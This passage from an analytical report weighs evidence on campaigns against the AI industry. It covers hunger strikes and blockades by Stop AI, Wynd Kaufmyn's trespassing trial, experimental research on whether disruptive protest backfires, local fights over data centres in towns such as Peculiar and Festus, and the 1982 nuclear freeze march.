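The industry also pays for influence, and spends more. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, founded it with the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* reported that Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million. He has said they have no plans to give more. At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute would need about 21 years to spend that much on videos. Leading the Future's sister organisation, Build American AI, used agencies to offer influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI.

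Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts on X and found that accounts tied to the industry, its political groups and the White House did much to spread the claim that AI safety is a paid campaign. He chose the accounts because they were spreading the claim, so his data can show who spread it most but not whether anyone coordinated or paid them. Some of the most frequent posters had no known industry ties. Johnston, who runs a group that monitors the AI industry, concedes that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too.

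A protest can be artificial because its paid organisers hide who employs them, or because the protesters don't believe what they are saying. Paying organisers is ordinary, and unions and climate groups do it too. Critics can reasonably object that Irreplaceable hasn't named its donors, and it could answer them by doing so. There is no evidence that the students were insincere. Students following a script from an organisation worried about extinction would probably have talked about extinction, not about exams, hiring and surveillance.

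Irreplaceable was open about its concern with extinction. On its home page it promises to prevent AI that threatens human existence, and the first quotation on the walkout page came from an Anthropic researcher who believes AI could kill everyone. This openness counts against a subtler charge, that the group uses popular complaints to build support for a less popular one. Research by the Seismic Foundation, which markets AI safety to the public, found that people rank extinction below job losses and damage to relationships among their worries about AI.

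## Hunger strikes, blockades and the effects of disruptive protest

Students who walked out of class on 20 October missed only a lecture or two, and their protest did not disrupt the AI companies. A few activists have gone further by refusing food outside a company's office or chaining its doors shut. They expect these tactics to win attention that a small march would not, while critics expect them to turn people against the cause. Psychologists have tested both expectations, though mostly on climate and animal rights protests.

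### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, the co-founder of Stop AI, set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and stopped eating. He lived on water, vitamins and electrolytes. That day he gave the security guard in the lobby a letter asking Dario Amodei for a meeting, and he planned to fast until Amodei agreed. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end* (2025), he wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.

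Michaël Trazzi began his own fast outside Google DeepMind's London office on 5 September, and Denys Sheremet soon joined him. Trazzi's single demand, made in an open letter quoted by Dazed (2025), was that Demis Hassabis publicly commit DeepMind to a conditional pause. Trazzi later took the same demand to the San Francisco marches.

Trazzi stopped after about a week because he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to eat. Sheremet carried on. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, when his "body was beginning to shut down", as he put it in Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Amodei had not replied by then.

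Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind immediately answered reporters' questions, according to Particle News' *Hunger strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind push for coordinated pause*, and Anthropic had not responded publicly after two weeks. Four months later, Hassabis spoke to Bloomberg in favour of a collective pause, but there is no evidence that the strike prompted his remark.

The strikes got three men into the press on both sides of the Atlantic, which is more than most marches of 20 people achieve. However, the coverage blurred their demands. The San Francisco Standard's headline presented all three as calling for an end to AI. Its article reported that both Trazzi and Reichstadter wanted a halt if other companies paused too, but Reichstadter had told Anthropic to stop immediately. Readers could easily have missed that Hassabis could have met Trazzi's demand with one sentence.

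Some people who shared the strikers' fears thought a hunger strike was the wrong tactic. One critic argued online that hunger strikes work when the target must either give in or look like a villain, and that AI companies would not abandon their business for a few outsiders. Trazzi answered that this applied mostly to Reichstadter. He was right that his own demand was much easier to grant, but Hassabis could still refuse it because few people would have thought him a villain for saying nothing.

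On the sixteenth day of his fast, Reichstadter cited the 1963 children's march in Birmingham, Alabama, as a precedent, according to *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*. He said that 5,000 schoolchildren had gone to jail, and that their arrests changed the whole country's view and led directly to civil rights law. But much of the march's effect on public opinion came from photographs of police using dogs and fire hoses on the marchers. Anthropic left Reichstadter alone on the pavement, so there was no similar confrontation to photograph.

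A company has more reason to listen to people it needs, such as its employees. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of disputes over AI systems, covers both Reichstadter's hunger strike and Google's decision in June 2018 not to renew a military AI contract. Thousands of Google employees had objected to the contract, and some had resigned. Reichstadter hoped to find "10 people of integrity" inside Anthropic, but no employee seems to have resigned over his hunger strike.

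### Stop AI's blockades and the trial

Police have arrested several members of Stop AI since 2024 for blockading AI offices and for other protests. The case that went furthest in the courts followed the blockade of 22 February 2025. Protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When they refused, officers cited them and cut the chain, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business* (2026).

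Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old retired teacher, was the first member of the group to stand trial in the city. Prosecutors charged her with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She could have received up to a year in jail.

Kaufmyn's defence was necessity, which excuses a crime if the defendant committed it to prevent a greater harm. It would have let Stop AI put the danger of AI before a jury, with Sam Altman as a witness. A member of the group's defence team served Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre in November 2025, but the court quashed it the next month. Stuart Russell testified for Kaufmyn, but the jury convicted her on all four counts in 2026.

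Jurors who shared her fears could still have done so. A necessity defense normally requires that the defendant had no adequate legal alternative, and the police had offered her one a few feet away.

Judge Michael Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said the judge had dismissed the business-interference count because of free-speech concerns. She planned to challenge the stay-away order and expected credits to halve the jail time. Kaufmyn surrendered on 14 August. The other protesters from that day do not appear to have stood trial.

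Kaufmyn's jailing drew more attention than her trial. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at the press conference that opened the trial, whereas the Guardian covered her surrender and the Indian broadcaster NDTV ran *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. David Krueger of Evitable said she could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". There is less evidence that the case brought in recruits. About 20 people stood with her at City Hall before the trial and about 20 when Stop AI announced the sentence, though most of the publicity came later. By then the group had begun to turn its attention to the city's legislators, but it returned to blocking company doors at Anthropic in November.

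Larger organisations have also taken up the tactic. On 10 August 2026, the Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT, an anti-AI group, organised a protest in which more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that police ended the occupation after two hours and arrested 13 people for unlawful entry. The students' signs read "OpenAI bought my Senator", and their wider campaign, which held actions in over 20 states that month, urged politicians to "Dump Big Tech". Unlike Kaufmyn, who feared extinction, the students objected mainly to the industry's political power and its effect on their prospects.

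### The attack on Sam Altman's home

An act of violence in April 2026 drew these peaceful protesters into a dispute over blame. On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home and set a gate alight. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan who, according to prosecutors, had written of AI and "impending extinction". The Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, and that his lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). There was also gunfire at the house within days of the firebomb, but the authorities have tied only the firebomb to hatred of AI, according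 to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* (2026).

Some commentators called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist. PauseAI condemned the attack in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), saying he had posted 34 messages on its public server in two years but had never held a role or attended an event. Stop AI also condemned the attack. Moreno-Gama had asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

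The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt blamed the campaigners anyway, arguing that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she pointed to an incident in November 2025 as an earlier warning. OpenAI had told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's other founder, was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted a fellow leader in an argument about abandoning nonviolence, and he then disappeared. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025, though Gazetteer SF still described Reichstadter as affiliated when Kaufmyn's trial opened.

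Both groups reply that organised protest gives frightened people an alternative to violence. This and Weiss-Blatt's argument could both be true, because a frightening message may push a few people towards violence while a local group holds others back. The case of one suspect who barely took part in either group is not enough evidence to tell which happens more often.

### Does disruption turn people against a cause?

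*The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports evidence for this from six experiments. Some participants learned about a protest with moderate tactics and others about one with extreme tactics, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The protesters' causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump.

In all six experiments, people supported the movement less when its tactics were extreme. In five, they also supported its central cause less. Participants' politics and earlier views on the issue made little difference. Many thought the extreme tactics were immoral and so felt they had less in common with the people using them.

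In newer experiments on climate protest, the researcher Jarren Nylund found that people who learned of extreme protests turned against the activists but did not become less supportive of climate action, according to Vote Earth Now's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*. In his second experiment, extreme protests left people more concerned about climate change, and more inclined to act on it, than moderate ones did. Experiments on peaceful protests about race and abortion, with British, American and Polish participants, have also found that people can dislike protesters without rejecting their demands.

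It isn't clear why Feinberg's participants turned against the cause and Nylund's did not. People may separate the cause from the protest more easily when they already know the subject well, as many do with climate change. But Americans also know the abortion debate well, so familiarity cannot be the whole explanation.

Asking people directly does not resolve the question. In the University of Pennsylvania's American survey, *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46 percent of respondents appeared to oppose disruptive tactics, while 40 percent said the tactics had no effect on their support for tackling climate change. Some of those opposed to the tactics may never have supported climate action, in which case the protests did not reduce their support.

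Experiments of this kind also leave out much of the reason for disrupting anything, which is to reach people who would never hear about a quiet march. Suppose that a million people hear about a blockade and 50,000 about a march. If 2 percent of the blockade's audience and 6 percent of the march's audience become interested enough to look up a campaign group, the numbers are

1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000 people for the blockade,

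50,000 × 0.06 = 3,000 people for the march.

The figures are invented. A researcher who showed each protest to the same number of people would correctly find the march three times as persuasive, even though the blockade brought in nearly seven times as many people. The blockade would also annoy many more people, which might be acceptable to a group that needs a few committed volunteers but might not be to one that needs a legislative majority.

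### When radicals help moderates

A disruptive group may lose support and still help a more moderate one. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for any change in support for moderate groups that results from the actions of radical ones. The effect can be positive or negative.

In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the description of the movement's other group varied. When that other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical and supported them more. A radical agenda without radical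 tactics did not have this effect.

Social Change Lab, a protest research organisation, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory in *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*. It surveyed 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate group, and to support it more. Across the whole sample, support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50 to 53 percent in two weeks.

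The change is small, and the survey had no comparison group of people who weren't exposed to the campaign. A United Nations climate summit was also in the news that fortnight. People who began following climate news because of the summit would have heard more about Just Stop Oil, and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth for reasons unrelated to the protests.

Social Change Lab had also commissioned three surveys of about 2,000 people each around an earlier wave of protests, on 29 March, 9 April and 19 April. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports that support for climate policies did not fall, but a fall of less than about 3 points could easily have gone undetected in samples of that size. People rated themselves slightly more likely to take part in environmental activism afterwards, but a difference that large would appear about 9 times in 100 by chance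 alone.

Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl came closer to a natural experiment in *Increase in Concerns about Climate Change Following Climate Strikes and Civil Disobedience in Germany* (2024). They used a large survey to compare people who happened to be interviewed shortly before a protest with people interviewed shortly after. Concern about climate change was on average 1.2 percentage points higher after protests, and the researchers found no reliable sign that it fell in any group.

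Feinberg's experiments may have produced less favourable results for disruption than these surveys because his participants learned about one protest and answered questions straight away, when any irritation was fresh. People surveyed in Britain and Germany came across the protests in the news or in a traffic jam, and talked about them with others. Irritation may fade faster than interest in the subject, but it may also build up over a long campaign, which a survey covering a fortnight would miss.

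### What could carry over to AI

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on disruptive protest against AI. *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 essay that looked for lessons in Europe's campaigns against genetically modified crops, noted that there was no significant research on whether AI protests work. Campaigners therefore have to extrapolate from evidence on protests for other causes.

People think less of groups that use extreme tactics. Researchers have found this across many movements, so it is the finding most likely to apply to AI protest, and Stop AI's blockades will probably make it unpopular. The dislike may be milder than for a blocked motorway, because a chained office door inconveniences a company's staff and visitors rather than commuters. These studies apply even less well to hunger strikes, because the strikers harm only themselves.

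The benefit to moderate groups is less likely to carry over to AI protest. Friends of the Earth had campaigned in Britain for half a century before the M25 protests, so people could easily tell it from Just Stop Oil. PauseAI dates from 2023, and Goldman had to explain to readers in an article that it and Stop AI were different groups with similar names. If the public sees a single anti-AI movement, a blockade cannot make PauseAI look moderate by comparison, and PauseAI may share the blame. Legislators and journalists who meet both groups can more easily see the contrast.

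Simpson's results suggest that Stop AI's tactics, rather than its more radical demand, would make PauseAI seem more reasonable. PauseAI would also have to keep its distance from Stop AI, as it did when Holly Elmore expelled that group's founders.

The effect of disruption on support for a pause is hardest to predict. In the campaigners' polls, most Americans already favour a pause, but many have given it little thought, so disruption could shift their opinions more than it would on climate change. However, voters still rank AI low among their concerns, so attention helps this movement more than it would help a well-known one.

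An experiment could settle some of this fairly cheaply. Social Change Lab's questionnaire for the M25 study, *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, asked for people's views on oil licences and home insulation before it introduced the two groups, so that feelings about the groups would not affect the policy answers. Researchers could show some participants a report of a PauseAI march and others the same report with a Stop AI blockade added, then ask about a pause before asking about either group. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point change from 50 percent, they would need about 4,400 participants for each report. They could also explain the difference between PauseAI and Stop AI to half of the participants shown each report. If the blockade helped PauseAI only among people given that explanation, PauseAI would have good reason to make itself better known before another blockade.

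## Local campaigns against data centres

Unlike the marchers in London and San Francisco, residents of small American towns have won binding decisions to stop projects. They oppose data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. Their reasons are mostly local. In North Carolina, opponents most often cite electricity, water, noise and the effect on nearby neighbourhoods, according to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*.

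### Peculiar, Missouri

Peculiar is a city of about 6,000 people south of Kansas City. According to *Peculiar Data Center* (Lewis, 2026), a large technology company approached the city's leaders in 2023 about building a data centre there, and the public was not told which company. Mayor Doug Stark announced the plan in January 2024. The developer, Diode Ventures, proposed a $1.5 billion campus of up to seven buildings on 504 acres, DatacenterDynamics reported. Diode's executives promised jobs and more than a billion dollars in tax revenue, most of it for the school district, according to The New York Times' *A Rural Missouri Town Fights Big Tech, and Itself*. The city then changed its rules to allow data centres on light industrial land.

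Residents planted yard signs, ran a booth at the farmers' market and signed petitions. Chad Buck, a resident, started a Facebook group that grew to nearly 1,000 members. Ledonne compared that to a sixth of the city's population in *Peculiar reverses zoning for data center after cries from neighbors*. Some members may have lived elsewhere, since people from nearby Raymore had joined the campaign and Stark complained that many opponents lived outside the city limits.

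Diode's executives at first met with residents, sometimes in their homes and once at a local winery. When that failed to win people over, the company limited its talks to closed meetings with the mayor and the city administrator. Residents resented the secrecy and began to fill the city's public meetings.

In August 2024 a standing-room crowd of about 60 watched Peculiar's elected council, the Board of Aldermen, vote unanimously for a 100-day moratorium on accepting or reviewing plans for data centres (Bassett, *Peculiar places 100-day moratorium on data centers*). In October the planning commission, which advises the board, split 3–3 on whether to ban data centres from light industrial land. When the board considered the ban a week later, on 21 October, thirteen people spoke, all against the project, and the aldermen approved the ban unanimously.

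Two aldermen said that city staff had misled them. Bassett reports in *Peculiar unanimously kills data center* that Robert Wells read out a statement saying staff had likened data centres to computer manufacturing and left out how much water and power they need. John Shatto apologised to the audience. Stark explained it differently, saying the aldermen "felt the pressure from this boisterous and ill-informed group".

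The aldermen blamed their staff and the mayor blamed the crowd, which suited each of them. Both explanations still give residents a large part in the result, because residents kept questioning what staff had told the board. The same board had allowed data centres months earlier, and no report mentions a shortage of power or money that would have ended the project anyway. The case that protest caused this decision is therefore much stronger than the case that the marches on AI companies caused anything that followed them.

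Diode lost less than the headlines suggested. It told a local television station that it had no active application in Peculiar because of the moratorium, and it was already developing at least three other campuses around Kansas City. Lewis thinks the dispute also damaged residents' trust in the city's leaders. Gamboa reports in *Peculiar, Missouri mayor resigns following impeachment charges, Shatto appointed* that Stark resigned in July 2025, after the aldermen had begun to impeach him, and that they chose Shatto to replace him. They had charged Stark with withholding financial information from the board, not with supporting the data centre.

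### Festus, where the council went ahead

A similar campaign in Festus, a suburb of St. Louis, failed to stop the council from approving a development agreement for a data centre on 30 March 2026. The developer, CRG Clayco, wanted to build the $6 billion project on about 360 acres. Erica Carter, who lives a few minutes' drive from the site, went to her first town meeting about it in November 2025, according to KCUR's *Missouri residents opposed a data center. Their effort became national news* (2026). Audacy's *Festus Voters Oust Councilmen Amidst Data Center Fight* reported that Mayor Sam Richards said in March 2026 he believed the opponents were a vocal minority.

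Eight days later, voters removed half of the council, all four members up for re-election, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Backlash Over $6B Data Center Flips Festus City Council* (2026). None of the four got more than 35 percent of the vote. Petitioners at the polling places collected signatures to recall Richards as well, Mansouri (2026) reported.

The opponents had shown that they were not a minority, but only after the council had made its decision. It is unclear whether the new members have been able to undo it. In Independence, near Kansas City, voters also removed council members who had granted tax breaks to a data centre. Government Technology's *Data Center Opposition Impacts Elections in Missouri City* described the project as still planned after the election.

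An early moratorium helped Peculiar's residents, because their aldermen never had an application to approve. The Festus council also had more money at stake, and the city administrator called the project a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. If council members shared the mayor's view of the opponents, they may have misjudged how many voters cared. Officials can misread a full meeting room in either direction, because it doesn't show what people who stayed home think.

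Other campaigns have won conditions on data centres. In St. Louis, many speakers asked for an outright ban, according to The St. Louis American. Planners instead tightened their draft rules after a hearing that lasted more than three hours. The new draft lowered the threshold for the strictest rules from 75 megawatts of power use to 30, and required major projects to sign a public impact agreement that the city's aldermen would have to approve (KRPS (2026)).

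### Why a town can refuse

A developer usually needs a local government's permission to build a data centre, so opponents can ask it to refuse. No American authority has to approve the training of a new AI model, so campaigners for a pause in AI development have to persuade a legislature to require such approval or persuade companies to stop voluntarily.

Local officials also represent few people. The 60 who came to the August meeting in Peculiar equalled 1 percent of the city's population. The same share of a congressional district would be more than 7,000 people, far more than any march against AI has drawn. A few dozen angry neighbours can unseat an alderman, even if a member of Congress may never hear of them.

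The harm from a data centre is also easy to see. A woman who lived opposite the Peculiar site told the aldermen that she had taken her house off the market because nobody would consider buying it. Residents elsewhere worry about paying for new power lines and pipes. Fortune (2026) quoted one of them, Lorraine McAvoy, as saying the cost "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility". *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* studied 43 disputes and found that the outcome depended partly on how tangible the harm was and on whether somebody had the authority to act. Both conditions usually hold for a proposed data centre, whereas people who fear extinction are warning of a harm that nobody has yet seen.

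Opponents can also hurt a project by delaying it, even without winning a vote. A data centre can take more than four years to deliver after the developer buys the land, and customers expect it by a certain date. At Project Jupiter, a campus planned for Oracle in New Mexico, state regulators postponed their review of the gas-fired power supply by three months and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments and the developer's plan to change its application. Another state office refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, expect first power in 2029. They conclude that local opposition rarely kills a large, well-funded project but can delay it by months.

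Local attempts to block data centres can face legal challenges, and a local government may instead support a project in return for benefits. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed moratorium after a state senator wrote that they had no authority to impose one and threatened legal action, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Developers have sued elsewhere, and Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* notes that several places have since withdrawn or replaced their moratoria. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits in return for supporting one proposed data centre, as Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans* reported.

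### How many projects opponents have stopped

News reports most often quote figures from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the company 10a Labs. In *Q1 2026* (2026), Data Center Watch counted at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. The number of opposition groups more than doubled that quarter, to 833 in 49 states, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*. In the second quarter, the tracker counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, and the number of groups rose only slightly, to 843, according to Uko's *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (2026).

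These totals combine cancelled and delayed projects. Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, had only nine cancelled projects in its database in February 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

Nor does a delay that comes after a protest have to come from it. Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the data centres planned for 2026 to be late, and Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, lists limited power and shortages of grid equipment among the causes, alongside local opposition. Suppose that 40 of 100 projects with organised opponents run late, and that 30 of 100 similar projects without opponents do too. A tracker that counts every late project with opponents will report 40, but opposition accounts for only about

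40 − 30 = 10 projects.

The figures are invented, and real ones are hard to collect because large projects without opponents are becoming rare. Project Jupiter would be hard to classify even with good data, because Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute its delay to the design of its power supply and the missing pipeline as well as to local opposition.

The dollar values are also doubtful, because many announced projects would never have opened. One company announced a campus called Data City that would use 5 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce, but it has published no news of the project since and shows no sign of building it. Blocking such a project costs the industry almost nothing. Knuhtsen and colleagues think most of the "blocked" projects were at this early stage, without equipment on order or a connection to the grid.

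Both sides of this dispute have a commercial interest in it. Data Center Watch sells reports on the political risks of building data centres, and those reports are more valuable if the risks are large. Knuhtsen and his co-authors were defending their own forecast, and they work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells construction forecasts to investors and technology companies. But SemiAnalysis checks individual sites against satellite images and official filings, which makes its count of actual construction more convincing than totals drawn from announcements.

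Counts of local moratoria and bans on data centres vary. In August 2026 the National League of Cities listed at least 76 local governments that had tried to restrict or ban data centres, most of them successfully. The list was incomplete, since nearly 40 local governments in Georgia alone had approved a moratorium. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* put the total above 300 by October. Most of the bans are temporary, and the League found only three permanent ones.

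Voters have usually backed restrictions when asked directly. In 2026, up to 4 November, they decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control, according to a count by the election website Ballotpedia quoted in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). But *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found limited evidence that data centres consistently decide elections between candidates, even though its publisher has an interest in finding such evidence.

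States have moved more slowly. On 14 July 2026, New York became the first to halt construction of large data centres, for up to a year. According to S&P Global, 14 other states had by then considered bills to ban or delay new ones, but six of those bills had failed and a governor had vetoed one.

### The effect on AI development as a whole

A ban in one town may only send a project to another. NPR Illinois (2026) reported that CRG Clayco's earlier proposal in St. Charles, Missouri, ended when the city passed a one-year moratorium in August 2025. By November, residents of Festus were meeting about the company's plans there. Two Republican legislators in North Carolina, David Willis and Jeff McNeely, argue that any data centre their state turns away will be built somewhere else, perhaps in Virginia or overseas. They offered no figures. Figures would be hard to get because developers often keep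 their customers' names secret, as Diode did, and researchers who can't identify a customer can't tell whether it found another site.

Towns also copy one another. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. Boise, Idaho, temporarily banned "mega data centers" in November 2026, although nobody had applied to build one. Such bans block no projects at first, but they reduce the number of places where developers can build later.

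So far, any effect on total capacity is small. A SemiAnalysis audit in October 2026 found about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres in areas with a moratorium, but expected delays to only three projects, with about 2.3 gigawatts between them. Most of the others were exempt or would not need the suspended permits until the moratorium had ended. The firm expected American companies to open 38 gigawatts in 2027, so the delayed projects were equal to

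2.3 ÷ 38 = 6 percent

of one year's additions. Even those projects may open later.

The audit does not cover every way opponents stop construction. It would miss the project in Peculiar, which ended before anyone applied, and a 2,100-acre project near the Manassas battlefield in Virginia, which its developer abandoned in July 2026 after protests and legal challenges. But if such losses were large, they should have lowered forecasts of total construction. Over the six months to June 2026, which included the record first quarter for blocked projects, SemiAnalysis changed its 2026 forecast for data centres that the largest technology companies build themselves by only about 1 percent.

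Construction also reached a record in the first half of 2026. Developers in North America's main markets had 7,481 megawatts under construction, 25 percent more than a year earlier, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*. They might have built more without opposition. Only 1.4 percent of existing capacity was vacant, so companies that lost a site had little spare capacity to use instead.

A shortage of data centres would not amount to a pause either, because a company with too few computers could still train its next model by leaving less capacity for its customers. A zoning board does not control that choice. Many local opponents are not asking for a pause. Buck said after the Peculiar vote that his group was "probably not even against data centers, if they're done correctly".

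The effect could become larger in 2028. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecasts 62.2 gigawatts of new American capacity that year, and developers have not started building most of it. Close to 30 percent is due in Texas, where the state's environmental agency stopped issuing permits to data centres on 21 September 2026. It is unclear how much local protest contributed to that decision. Barkin and colleagues call a long freeze in Texas the biggest risk to their forecast. Texas officials were already auditing requests to connect to the grid when the freeze began, and the auditors aim to report by 10 December. Governor Greg Abbott could lift the freeze soon after that, but if Texas waits for new laws to take effect in late summer 2027, developers there will have lost almost a year.

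## The 1982 march for a nuclear freeze

Residents of Peculiar could stop a data centre because it needed the city's approval. The American campaign for a nuclear freeze also began with local votes, although towns had no power to block nuclear missiles. It is best known for the march in New York on 12 June 1982, which Irreplaceable cited as a precedent for its October walkout. The dates fit poorly with the group's suggestion that the march made the superpowers pull back. President Reagan began to soften his language two months before the march, and the main disarmament treaty of his presidency came five years after it.

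### Two years of local votes

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. That December Randall Forsberg, a disarmament researcher, urged them to ask both countries to stop together. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, quotes her prediction that "the great majority of the American people" would then agree with them. In April 1980 she and three of the groups published her proposal for a halt to testing, production and deployment. It would keep the two arsenals roughly equal and open the way to cuts.

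Forsberg and a colleague planned to win over peace groups first, then large interest groups, then the wider public, and to enter electoral politics last. But supporters in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980, to the dismay of the movement's leaders, and it won in 59 of 62 towns. David Cortright, who led the peace group SANE, notes that these districts voted for Reagan.

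The campaign held its first national conference in March 1981 and put its headquarters in St. Louis, away from the established peace groups of the East Coast. Activists took freeze resolutions to churches, unions, city councils and state legislatures. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze, and by midyear the campaign was active in three-quarters of the country's congressional districts. An activist interviewed by WGBH recalled that in 1980 and 1981 people thought there was no movement because the national media did not report on it.

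The organisers of the New York march timed it to coincide with a United Nations special session on disarmament. According to the Foreign Policy Association (2012), they included Cortright, Cora Weiss of Riverside Church and Terry Provance of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation. Their coalition included groups well to the left of the freeze campaign. Myerson (2022), in *Forty Years Ago, a Million People Descended on New York’s Central Park*, recalls helping to organise the day as head of the US Peace Council, a post he took at the Communist Party's request. The march called for freezing the arms race and spending the money on human needs.

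Buses brought people from around the country, and the marchers walked four miles from the United Nations to Central Park. Irreplaceable says "they walked out in 1982", but the march was on a Saturday, so most of them had no class or job to leave that day.

Estimates of the crowd vary by a factor of two. Police put it at more than 750,000 by mid-afternoon, and the Arms Control Association gives a million by the end of the day. *Huge turnout for anti-nuke rally* (Chapman and Kramer, 1982), published in a student newspaper three days after the march, reported "more than half a million". Some of the gap could come from counting everyone who attended at any point, as Pull the Plug did in London. As a rough check, a million people at two per square metre would need 50 hectares, and the Great Lawn, where the rally took place, covers about 5. Most of a crowd that size would have had to stand elsewhere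 in the park or in the surrounding avenues, which were also packed. Even half a million is 500 times the highest figure for any single march against AI.

### What happened in Washington, and when

Reagan took office in 1981 intending to modernise the American arsenal before negotiating over it. In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution. Robert McFarlane, who later became national security adviser, then chaired a group of officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies that campaigned around the country against the freeze.

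Reagan also changed his tone. On 17 April he said in a radio address that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you." On 9 May he proposed talks on reducing long-range missiles. The talks opened in Geneva on 29 June, 17 days after the march, but he had proposed them almost five weeks before it. The movement may well have prompted the offer, but the Central Park march could have done so only if officials were reacting to the plans for it.

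The march did not change many minds about the freeze. Five polls taken in 1983 found an average of 72 percent in favour and 20 percent against, almost the same as in six polls from 1982. According to Cortright, support had been at least 70 percent since pollsters first asked about the idea. If the march had an effect, it was probably to show politicians how much people cared.

In the autumn of 1982, ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties voted on measures supporting a nuclear freeze. Together, these places held about a third of the American electorate. The freeze won in nine of the states and all but three of the other places. About 18 million people voted on it and 10.7 million voted yes, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico. None of the measures bound the federal government.

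On 5 August 1982, less than eight weeks after the march, the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. It passed one in May 1983 by 278 to 149. Between the two votes, the ballot measures went to voters and the Democrats gained 26 House seats, though the recession had much to do with that gain.

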